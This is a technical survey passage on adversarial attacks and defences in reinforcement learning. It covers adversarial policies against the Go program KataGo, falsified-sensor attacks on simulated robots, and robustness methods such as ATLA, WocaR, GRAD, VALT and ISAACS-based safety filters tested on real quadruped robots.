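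In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Attacks succeeded only after the researchers let the players send each other any of 50 messages. The messages had no effect on the score, and a perfect player would ignore them. When the controller trained against two opponents, attackers needed at least as many training steps as the controller had used. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit.

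Czempin and Gleave suspect that the necessary population size depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. Laser tag allows many variations and Simple Push only a handful. But both games are much simpler than humanoid wrestling, and the researchers used only one attack method, so the results do not show how many opponents a humanoid controller would need.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turned attacker effort into a definition. For a controller $\pi$ and a win rate $r$, they consider

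$$C_r(\pi)=\text{the least computation that trains an attacker to beat }\pi\text{ in a fraction } r \text{ of games},$$

where the attacker may use no more computation per move than the controller. An experiment can only give an upper bound on $C_r$, because a better training method might be cheaper. For $r=0.5$ there is also a bound that needs no experiment. An attacker could repeat the controller's own training and win half the games against it, so $C_{0.5}$ is never more than the controller's training cost.

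### A Go program that loses to a weak player

The wrestlers were below human level, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility with KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

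Wang and colleagues trained their attackers in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever the attacker won often enough.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training for the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1000 games.

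The researchers trained a second attacker from scratch against the patched program, and it learned a different strategy, now known as the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

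This attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4096 visits, and its win rate stayed within two percentage points of that whether or not the passing rule was in force. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. It had trained for 2223 GPU-days, which Tseng and colleagues later estimated was about a tenth of KataGo's training.

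An equilibrium policy for Go would win at least half its games against any opponent if each player took black in half of them. A controller that loses 97 percent of its games falls at least 47 percentage points short of that. Amateurs beat the attacker, so it is not a strong player. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without using a computer.

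### KataGo's patches

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding self-play games that started from positions with the cyclic attack under way. These made up 0.08 percent of self-play games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This was enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits. But further training of the attacker made the attack work again, and the same happened with later versions.

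The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those from Tseng and colleagues. The first attacker started from scratch, and each of the others continued from an earlier cyclic attacker.

| KataGo version | Added attacker training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | 2223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
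| May 2023 | 1155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each patch worked against the attackers it was built for. After the developer added positions from the December 2023 attack, that attacker's win rate at 4096 visits dropped from 65 to 3 percent. But the next attacker reached a 75 percent win rate with about a quarter of the added training.

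The later attackers needed less compute to train, but this does not show that the patches made KataGo easier to attack. These attackers started from earlier ones, and the researchers had improved their training settings in the meantime. The last attacker also beat the December 2023 version more often than its predecessor had, winning 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27 percent. The predecessor's win rate had therefore understated that version's weakness. A low win rate or a high compute requirement may reflect an inefficient attack rather than a strong defence.

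Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the cyclic trick. This attacker found a different trick, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more. Patching stopped the attack, and the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

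These results come from older networks. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but the researchers did not attack them because their software would have needed extra work to run them. In April 2026, KataGo's website announced another large, very strong network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's patches made up only a tiny share of its training, so Tseng and colleagues tried a heavier defence. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the attacker further.

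Unlike in the wind game, the two sides did not cycle. Each new KataGo version usually beat all earlier attackers once it had at least 16 visits, and most new attackers could beat all earlier versions of KataGo. KataGo may have kept beating old attackers because its training data still included games from every earlier round. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against.

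The ninth attacker, which the final version had not trained against, beat it in 59 percent of games at 4096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The paper's introduction gives the attacker's win rate as 90 percent, presumably with less search. Training the attacker, including all earlier rounds, took 26 percent as much compute as training the final KataGo version.

Every attacker in the nine rounds used some form of the cyclic attack, but the size and shape of the small group inside the ring varied. These differences hardly matter to a human, because capturing the inner group in time defeats every version. KataGo's networks overfitted to the shapes they had seen and did not generalise reliably to new ones, even after thousands of examples.

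### Did the attacks become more expensive?

The training figures for the nine rounds at first suggest that the defences became harder to beat. The first attacker trained for 238 GPU-days and progressed to practising against KataGo at 1024 visits. The fifth trained for 862 GPU-days and reached only 32 visits, and the ninth trained for 1005 GPU-days and reached only 512.

Part of the increase came from how the experiment was run. From the fourth round on, the researchers used a setting that made KataGo play more strongly during the attacker's training. They also think a better choice of practice opponents could have saved 420 of the fourth round's 1195 GPU-days. Some attackers probably got stuck during training. The fifth, sixth and eighth did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the ninth beat those same versions.

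Two further attackers give a cleaner comparison because they trained only against the final KataGo version. The first started from the early checkpoint that lacked the cyclic trick. At 256 visits, it won more than 60 percent of games after about 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the unpatched program. After 1401 GPU-days, it won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4096 visits, and its progress had stalled.

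The second continued from the original cyclic attacker and needed just 211 more GPU-days to win 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but it won 5 percent at 4096 visits. The original attacker's skill had carried over quickly to high search, winning 97 percent of games against the unpatched program.

Nine rounds therefore did little to raise the training compute an attacker needs to beat KataGo at a few hundred visits, where it already plays at a superhuman level. They did make it harder to find an attack that works at 4096 visits or more, but how much harder is unknown. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a stalled attacker might also improve with more training.

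Defending KataGo also took more compute than attacking it. Training it against known attackers took 282 GPU-days for all nine rounds, and finding those attackers took 5114, about 18 times as much. Excluding the ninth attacker, which came after the last repair, the defence took about 4400 GPU-days in total. Each of the two further attackers needed much less new training than that.

The defended program also became weaker at ordinary play. With both programs at 4096 visits, the original KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the final defended version. Mixing self-play games into the training had limited this loss but not prevented it, as with the runner that trained against both an attacker and a normal blocker.

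The Go results also suggest that a fresh-adversary test could easily overestimate a controller's robustness if the tester starts attackers in only one way. An attacker that continues from an earlier one may miss new kinds of attack, and the gift attack came from an early checkpoint. But against the patched and defended versions, the attackers that still worked when the program used a very large amount of search had all continued from successful cyclic attackers.

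### Other networks and larger populations

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may evaluate a large ring of stones badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After a further 409 GPU-days of training, a new version of the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network is not the sole cause of the weakness.

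Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* with a network that alternates the two designs. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a ring, the existing cyclic attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the mixed network 24 percent of the time. But KataGo's patches had also stopped existing attackers, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so their result does not show whether the improvement would last.

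Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, since a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore strange positions. They propose population methods such as policy-space response oracles. Newer experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter support this only in part. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that policy-space response oracles and league training, which also maintains a population of players, made controllers harder to exploit than training a single player did. When two players learned independently, new opponents reached success rates of 96 and 91 percent, depending on the side they played. None of the methods reliably produced a player that resisted exploitation.

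Limited computing power is one obstacle to larger populations because it leaves their members poorly trained, as *DiffFP* points out. In Go, the defender would need many strong and varied attackers, and Tseng and colleagues needed hundreds of GPU-days to train a single one.

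## Attacked sensors: one attack in training, another in the test

Training an attacker that falsifies a simulated robot's sensor readings takes much less compute than training a Go attacker, so researchers can test a single controller against more than a hundred such attackers. They can also compare how well the controller handles the kind of attack it trained with and other kinds under the same limit.

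### How a false reading reaches the robot

The attacker never touches the robot. The simulator calculates the true state $s$, the attacker replaces it with a false state $\hat s$, and the controller chooses its action from $\hat s$. A bound $\epsilon$ limits the error in every single reading:

$$\max_i|\hat s_i-s_i|\le\epsilon .$$

Most of the experiments below use 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

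A false reading does harm only through the controller's reaction to it, whereas a force moves the robot whatever the controller does. The controller therefore partly determines what an attacker can achieve with false readings. In the linear system with one state, a controller with $K=-6$ issues the command $u=6x$, so a reading that is off by 0.1 makes the command off by 0.6. With $K=-4$, the same false reading makes the command off by only 0.4. Because the effect depends on the controller, a fixed limit on forces or motor commands cannot describe this disturbance class. A gentler controller gives the attacker less influence, but one gentler than $K=-3.78$ no longer keeps the system stable.

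A small change in a sensor reading can sharply change a neural network's output. One defence that needs no adversary is a smoothness penalty, which discourages very different actions for similar readings.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021; not the Zhang who studied the linear system) shows that smoothness alone is not enough, using an example without a neural network. An agent crosses a grid with traps, and the attacker may shift the agent's reported position by one square. The route that is best with true readings then repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. A policy that also used past readings, with a memory of only eight states, almost eliminated the effect.

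Memory helps when a frozen adversary falsifies sensor readings, because the controller has only clues about the true state and earlier readings can add to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some of their controllers a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. This reason for memory does not apply when a frozen adversary pushes, since the controller still sees the true state and so has an ordinary one-player problem.

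### Learning the worst false readings

The attacker has the easier problem, because it sees the true state. Once the controller is frozen, the attacker's action is the false state $\hat s$, and the next state follows

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$ is the probability that the controller takes action $a$ when it receives $\hat s$, and $p$ describes the robot's physics. The attacker can therefore learn as in the fresh-adversary test, without access to the controller's weights.

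Earlier attacks chose each false reading by a fixed rule. The critic attack, for example, looks for readings that lower the future reward estimated by the controller's critic network. The Robust Sarsa attack trains a better estimate for the same purpose. Learned attackers do more damage because they are trained on whole runs. An ordinarily trained Ant scored 5687 with true readings and 268 under Robust Sarsa. Under the learned attack it scored −872, because the attacker made it run backwards.

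Zhang and colleagues then trained the controller and such an attacker in turns, updating each once per round. They call this alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It resembles RARL, except that the controller learns from the false readings it received.

Their tests were stricter than most of those in the robot experiments. They trained 21 controllers per method and reported the one with median robustness, whereas Pinto and colleagues had listed the best of 50. They then trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each reported controller and kept the most harmful one. They also ran five other attacks, including random noise.

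An older defence by Pattanaik and colleagues, which trains the controller on the critic attack, showed the clearest sign of overfitting. On Hopper, this controller scored 2755 with true readings and 2681 under the critic attack, so it seemed almost immune to that attack. Under the learned attack it scored only 291, while a controller with no adversarial training scored 636.

On HalfCheetah, the same defence scored 5440 under the critic attack, 447 under the learned attack and 2910 under random noise, which involves no search for weaknesses. The ordinary controller scored −660 under the learned attack and 5486 under the same noise. Training on one attack had therefore helped against the learned attack, the strongest on this robot, but hurt against random noise, the simplest.

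ATLA controllers held up much better, but alternation was only part of the reason. The most robust version combined it with memory and the smoothness penalty, and its lowest score on Ant across the six attacks was 3765. The lowest score was 716 for alternation with memory but no penalty, and 33 for alternation alone. Training with the penalty alone, and no adversary, gave a lowest score of 2511.

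### Two kinds of learned attack

Sun and colleagues introduced a stronger attack, PA-AD, in 2022. Its learner chooses only the direction in which to shift the controller's action, and a separate calculation finds a false reading that produces the shift. For Ant, the learner chooses 8 numbers per step instead of 111. Unlike the earlier learned attack, which later papers call SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the controller's network.

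*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared controllers trained against each kind of attack. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs. Bold marks the kind of attack used in training. The controllers trained against SA-RL are the ATLA version with memory and the smoothness penalty. WocaR is the paper's own method, which trains no attacker.

| Robot and training | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
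|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, against SA-RL | 3291 | 3165 | 2244 | **1772** | 1232 |
| Hopper, against PA-AD | 3449 | 3325 | 3002 | 1529 | **2521** |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3616 | 3633 | 3277 | 2390 | 2579 |
| Ant, ordinary | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |
| Ant, against SA-RL | 5359 | 5366 | 4136 | **3765** | 220 |
| Ant, against PA-AD | 5469 | 5496 | 4124 | 3694 | **2986** |
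| Ant, WocaR | 5596 | 5558 | 4339 | 3822 | 3164 |

The Ant controller trained against SA-RL lost 94 percent of its reward when the attack changed to PA-AD, although both attacks obey the same bound. The losses were 30 percent on Hopper, 49 percent on HalfCheetah and 67 percent on Walker2d.

Part of each loss arises because PA-AD is the stronger attack, which also did more harm to the ordinary controllers in the table. Comparing the two hardened controllers shows specialisation more clearly. On all four robots, each outscored the other under the attack it was trained against, by only 2 to 16 percent under SA-RL but by at least 49 percent under PA-AD.

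On Hopper, the controller trained against PA-AD scored 2521 under PA-AD but only 1529 under the older attack. PA-AD is usually the stronger attack, but an engineer who tested this controller only with PA-AD would have overestimated its worst-case score by at least 65 percent. On Walker2d, training against PA-AD produced a robot that hops on one leg, which Liang and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

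The bold scores are rewards against new attackers of the same kind as the original training adversary, but trained against the finished controller. The table therefore shows the effect of changing the kind of attack, and the full gap within the class may be larger.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, replaces the attacker with a second critic. For each state, it considers the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ of all actions into which some permitted false reading could mislead the controller. The second critic then learns a value $\underline{Q}$ that satisfies

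$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the current step and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. Liang and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the lowest total reward that any attacker within the bound could cause. The controller trains to raise both this value and its ordinary reward. A smoothness penalty also applies, with more weight on states where a wrong action would cost a lot.

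The exact solution would not depend on one adversary, because the minimum is taken over the whole disturbance class. In practice, three approximations replace the adversary.

The first replaces the set of misleading actions with a larger set that is easy to calculate, by passing upper and lower bounds through the network. Suppose an error in one reading always moves two motors in opposite directions. The bounds treat the motors separately, so they also allow both to move the same way, which no false reading could cause. This makes the estimate too pessimistic, which errs on the safe side.

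The second is a search for the minimum using 50 steps of gradient descent. If the search misses the worst action, the estimate is too optimistic.

The third is the critic, a neural network that learns from runs without an attacker, so its estimates may be poor for states that only an attacker would bring about. The proof also assumes a controller that reacts only to the current reading, but the tested WocaR controllers have memory, which past false readings can corrupt.

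Liang and colleagues checked the estimate on Walker2d and Ant, where it rose and fell with the actual reward under PA-AD. The estimate and the reward have different scales, so the check does not show whether the estimate is above or below the true worst case.

WocaR nevertheless had the highest score in the table under both learned attacks on both robots, although its lead over the next best Ant controller under SA-RL was small. It also needed less training. On Hopper, it used 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.6 hours for ATLA.

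The same idea is simpler for altered motor commands, as Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. The adversary adds an error $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ to each command, so the reachable actions form a box of fixed size around the chosen one. The worst-case value of a state is then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)\big],$$

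and nobody has to calculate bounds through the controller's network. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation and improvement with exact values leads to the best robust policy. Their practical versions still rely on a learned critic and a gradient search. One version gives a single fixed command for each state, so it could not toss the coin that the squared-reward game requires.

Direct estimation makes training depend on the accuracy of the estimate instead of the behavior of one attacker. An inaccurate estimate is harder to notice than a weak attacker, because the controller is never run under attack during training. The finished controller still has to be tested against trained attackers.

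### Errors that persist from one step to the next

A step-by-step attacker may report that a robot leans far left and, one step later, that it leans far right. Real disturbances usually change more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If $p_t=\hat s_t-s_t$ is the error at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

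$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so a reading needs ten steps to move from its lowest permitted error to its highest.

Every attack that obeys both limits also obeys the first. If $\mathcal{N}_{\text{link}}$ denotes the time-linked attacks and $\mathcal{N}$ the full class, then for any controller

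$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}_{\text{link}}}J(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}J(\pi,\nu).$$

The best time-linked attack cannot be more harmful than the best step-by-step attack. In the experiments, however, the learned time-linked attackers did more damage to WocaR. Its robot tended to fall to one side, and its reward rose again as the researchers relaxed the second limit. The attackers with more freedom must therefore have missed more harmful attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a smaller set of choices is easier to search and that a steady error in one direction is often harmful.

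This weakens the earlier evidence for WocaR. WocaR's scores under step-by-step attackers overestimated its worst-case performance, because a stronger attack existed within the same bound.

Liang and colleagues responded with GRAD, which uses policy-space response oracles to train the controller and its attackers over a growing set of strategies. The attackers stay within both limits, which rise gradually from zero during the first half of training.

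Under time-linked sensor attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45 percent higher than that of the strongest competing method. It also did well against step-by-step attacks, although it had trained on time-linked ones. Another test limited how far the sensor error could move from its average over the last ten steps, so even GRAD faced a somewhat unfamiliar attack. On Hopper, GRAD scored 2869, compared with 2334 for alternating training against PA-AD and 2256 for WocaR. On Humanoid, the scores were 2736, 1573 and 2017. On HalfCheetah, GRAD's lead over WocaR was only 5 percent, less than the standard deviation.

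These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the growing set, because GRAD also trained for longer. It trained for 10 million steps on the easier robots and 20 million on Ant and the Humanoid, while the alternating methods trained for 2 million and 10 million, respectively. The researchers trained an alternating method on time-linked attacks, so familiarity with the attack cannot explain all of GRAD's lead. But they would need to train that method for as many steps as GRAD to separate the effect of the growing set from that of longer training. Their proof of convergence covers only tasks with a finite number of actions, which excludes these robots.

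GRAD still did badly on one robot when the physics changed. When the researchers restricted a motor in HalfCheetah's back leg, GRAD's reward fell from 6047 to 1369. A method designed for modelling errors scored slightly lower, at 1143. Stiffening a joint reduced GRAD's reward by 23 percent on Hopper but only 4 percent on the Walker.

### An adversary calculated from the controller's own critic

Alternating training uses many simulated steps because the attacker's old data come from a controller that has since changed. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored data from earlier policies, need far fewer steps but do not fit this scheme well. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) removes the attacker's separate learning process. It proves that, for a fixed controller, the best attacker's value function is the controller's worst-case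 value with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both the controller and the attacker.

In their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), the adversary does not always choose the worst reading. It chooses each permitted reading with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted readings and $V(s,\hat s)$ is the reward the controller can expect after reacting to $\hat s$. Suppose only two readings are possible and lead to rewards of 10 and 12. With $\alpha=1$, the adversary picks the more harmful one 88 percent of the time. With $\alpha=10$, it does so only 55 percent of the time. The controller thus meets many false readings instead of one attacker's favourites. A second version mixes uniform noise with the worst reading that a gradient search can find.

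VALT needed 0.5 to 3 million steps per robot, compared with 10 to 20 million for alternating training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in the earlier papers. Nakanishi and colleagues also retrained the older methods and attacked every controller with learners based on either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC).

The algorithm used to train the attacker strongly affected the controller's score. On Walker2d, a PPO controller with only the smoothness penalty scored 4101 against SA-RL attackers trained with PPO and 293 against those trained with SAC. On Hopper, the order was reversed, with scores of 1528 against PPO attackers and 3686 against SAC attackers. Testing with only one algorithm would have missed a serious weakness on one of the two robots.

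Alternating training produced a similar failure. For Ant, the researchers paired a SAC controller with a PPO attacker that used the PA-AD technique. The finished controller's average score was 4077 against new attackers of that kind, but −354 against PA-AD attackers trained with SAC.

WocaR was vulnerable too. Its Ant controller scored 5501 with true readings, 896 under PA-AD attackers trained with PPO and −637 under PA-AD attackers trained with SAC. On Walker2d, however, its lowest score was 3791, higher than the lowest score of any other PPO method. The retrained controllers may differ from the originals. The ATLA controller for Ant scored 2408 under PA-AD in this paper but 220 in the WocaR paper, so scores are comparable only within one paper.

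VALT's advantage depends on the robot. On HalfCheetah, the lowest score of its better version across eight attacks was 4647, compared with 3504 for the next best method. On Hopper, it led by a negligible 14 points. Controllers trained with just the smoothness penalty did best in the worst case on the other two robots, scoring 5180 to VALT's 4981 on Walker2d and 3196 to 2757 on Ant. However, the Ant controller with the penalty had trained for 10 million steps, and VALT's for only 3 million.

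The most harmful attack on both VALT controllers for Ant was a gradient search, rather than a learned attack, for readings that the controller's own critic rated as bad. VALT's second version was trained with a very similar search, yet it scored 1487 under this attack, compared with 4944 under PA-AD attackers trained with SAC. A controller trained on a calculated worst case could therefore fail against a closely related calculation.

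## Robot safety controllers trained as a game against disturbances

The adversaries discussed so far tried to lower a controller's total reward. Safe reinforcement learning has the stricter aim of keeping the robot out of failure states such as falls and collisions. An average score is misleading here because a walker that falls once in 100 pushes has still failed. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, compare robots with elevators, which engineers certify for every load up to the limit, not just 95 percent of them. By that standard, a single harmful disturbance that the training adversary missed makes a controller unsafe.

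### The closest approach to failure

Let $x$ be the state of the robot, $u$ the controller's command and $d$ a disturbance from a bounded set. The physics $f$ gives the next state, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,d_t)$. The designer chooses a margin $g(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure states. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A run's score is the lowest margin reached, so a car that passes three obstacles at 2, 0.5 and 3 metres scores 0.5. The safety value of a state is this score under the best control and the worst disturbances:

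$$V(x)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal N}\ \min_{t}\ g(x_t).$$

If $V(x)\ge 0$, some controller can avoid failure from $x$ whatever the adversary does within its limits. The value satisfies an equation named after Isaacs, who studied such games in the 1950s:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can still secure from the next state. The adversary chooses $d$ after seeing the command $u$, because the minimum over $d$ is inside the maximum over $u$.

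Suppose a robot is 5.5 metres from a wall and approaches it at 4 metres per step. After each step, the brakes can reduce the speed by up to 3 metres per step, and a tailwind can add up to 1. In the worst case, even with full braking, the robot covers 4 metres, slows to 2 metres per step, and covers 2 more metres before stopping. It needs 6 metres to stop, so the value is −0.5, although the current margin is 5.5. Without the tailwind, it would stop after 5 metres, 0.5 metres short of the wall.

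Numerical methods can solve this equation on a grid for systems with up to five or six state variables. A four-legged robot has 36, so researchers turn to reinforcement learning, which works better with a discounted version:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\,\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_{u\sim\pi,\,d\sim\nu}\Big[\min\big\{g(x),\,V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $1-\gamma$ acts like the probability that the run ends at the current step. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over the random actions of both policies.

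Discounting makes the value too optimistic. With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot near the wall has a value of 0.28, which wrongly marks it as safe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is −0.42, and it approaches the correct −0.5 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Keeping past opponents in training

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three networks to solve the discounted equation approximately. A critic estimates the safety value of a state, a command and a disturbance. The controller learns to raise this estimate and the adversary learns to lower it. The critic and the adversary are updated several times for every controller update, which keeps the adversary closer to a best response. This resembles the double loop for the linear system, except that *ISAACS* does not fully train the adversary at each step.

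A stored ranking of past adversaries is meant to keep the controller from overfitting to the latest one. At intervals, the program adds the current controller to one list and the current adversary to another, then plays the listed controllers against the listed adversaries. If a list gets too long, the program drops the policy with the worst record. Each training run uses an adversary drawn from the list with probability proportional to $e^{m}$, where $m$ is its win rate. If $m$ is a fraction, an adversary that wins 90 percent of its games is drawn only about twice as often as one that wins 10 percent, so the controller keeps training against weaker adversaries too.

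The idea follows the populations of opponents used by Vinitsky and colleagues, but these opponents come from different stages of training instead of different starting weights. The protection is only partial because, although the controller learns from the stored disturbances of many opponents, the critic evaluates actions as if the newest adversary will act from the next step onward. Hsu and colleagues' main experiments do not compare training with and without the ranking, so its contribution is unclear.

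### Comparison with a computed worst case

The tests used a simulated car on a straight road with five obstacles. The car has five state variables, two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The adversary could alter the rate of change of all five. This system is just small enough for the grid method, so the researchers computed a reference solution on 91 million grid cells. The reference solution provided a strong adversary that was not used to train the learned controller.

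Controllers trained without disturbances, or with random ones, quickly became unsafe as the researchers raised the disturbance limit. The controller trained against the strongest learned adversary nearly matched the reference controller. Against the reference adversary, it still failed when started from 10.4 percent of the states that the reference controller could keep safe.

The adversary learned during training was also fairly strong. The learned controller failed against the reference adversary from some states, and simulations with the learned adversary wrongly predicted that 12 percent of those states were safe.

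The true figures may be worse, because the reference adversary's strategy is optimal against a perfect controller. A learned controller has weaknesses that a perfect one lacks, and an adversary trained against it might find more of them.

### Overriding unsafe commands

A safety controller only keeps the robot safe, so a separate task controller has to do the robot's job. A safety filter lets the task controller act as long as the safety controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the safety controller.

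The simplest filter checks whether the critic's estimate is positive. Another runs one simulation in which the task controller acts for one step and the safety controller then takes over against the learned adversary. Both filters can approve a command that leads to failure if the critic is wrong or the adversary is weak.

Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a filter that does not trust the learned adversary:

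1. Simulate the task controller's command for one step and the learned safety controller for the next $H$ steps, without any disturbance.
2. Add a linear controller that steers the car back towards this planned path.
3. Calculate a region around each point of the path that contains every position to which the permitted disturbances could push the car.
4. Allow the task command only if none of these regions touches a failure state and the steering corrections stay within the motors' limits.

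If the check succeeds, the car has a plan that keeps it safe for at least $H+1$ steps under every permitted disturbance. This guarantee holds even if the networks learned poorly, because a bad safety controller produces plans that fail the check. But it requires the physical model's error to be no larger than the permitted disturbance, and the calculated regions to include the errors of the linear approximation. In the experiments, the researchers allowed for those approximation errors by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5 percent, so the guarantee holds there only if 5 percent was enough. The guarantee extends beyond the horizon only if the plan also ends in a region where some known controller can keep the car safe forever.

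With a horizon of 50 steps, this filter kept the car safe in every test run against the reference adversary. The filter that used a simulated match kept it safe in 99 percent of runs, and the one that used the sign of the critic's estimate did so in 94 percent. Requiring the critic's estimate to exceed 0.05 also prevented every failure, but someone had to find that threshold by trial and error. All 395 test runs started from states in which the learned safety controller was known to survive the reference adversary, so a filter only had to hand control to that controller in time. The first filter's perfect score therefore does not contradict the failures from 10.4 percent of safe states.

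The robust filter's drawback is that it is more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues report that it overrode the task controller five times as often as the least restrictive filter based on the grid solution.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) measures safety by the least total disturbance effort that would cause a failure. This distinguishes states where a small push could cause failure from those where it would take a long, high-effort attack. Its guarantees apply to the exact value of that effort, not to the network that estimates it, so they leave the same gap between theory and the learned controller that the robust filter was designed to close.

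### Four-legged robots and unfamiliar disturbances

Calculating regions for all possible disturbances makes a filter very cautious, so Nguyen and colleagues went back to simulating a single match for robots with 36 state variables. They trained the safety controller with an extended version of ISAACS. The adversary could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons, and the ground was always flat. Before approving a task command, the filter simulates up to three seconds of play against the learned adversary. The safety controller has to reach a stable stance within that time without letting anything but the robot's feet touch the ground.

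If the controller is predicted to lose even to a weak adversary, then a permitted disturbance can bring the robot down, as far as the simulator is accurate. A prediction that the controller will win is much weaker evidence, because a stronger adversary might have beaten it.

In tests on a real Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, people pulled the walking robot with a rope. With the simulated-match filter, the robot withstood 53 of 56 tugs and fell in three of ten runs. The weakest tug that toppled it reached 52.7 newtons, slightly more than the training limit. With a filter based on the critic, it withstood 22 of 28 tugs. On a course with a slope and two foam mounds, which were outside the training conditions, the robot stayed upright in all ten runs with the simulated-match filter, but in only five with either the critic filter or the unprotected task controller.

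On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter failed only under tugs above 104 newtons, twice the training limit. It kept the robot up in eight of ten runs, and the manufacturer's own walking controller did so in seven. The researchers caution that hand-pulled tugs are never identical, so these small samples support only rough comparisons.

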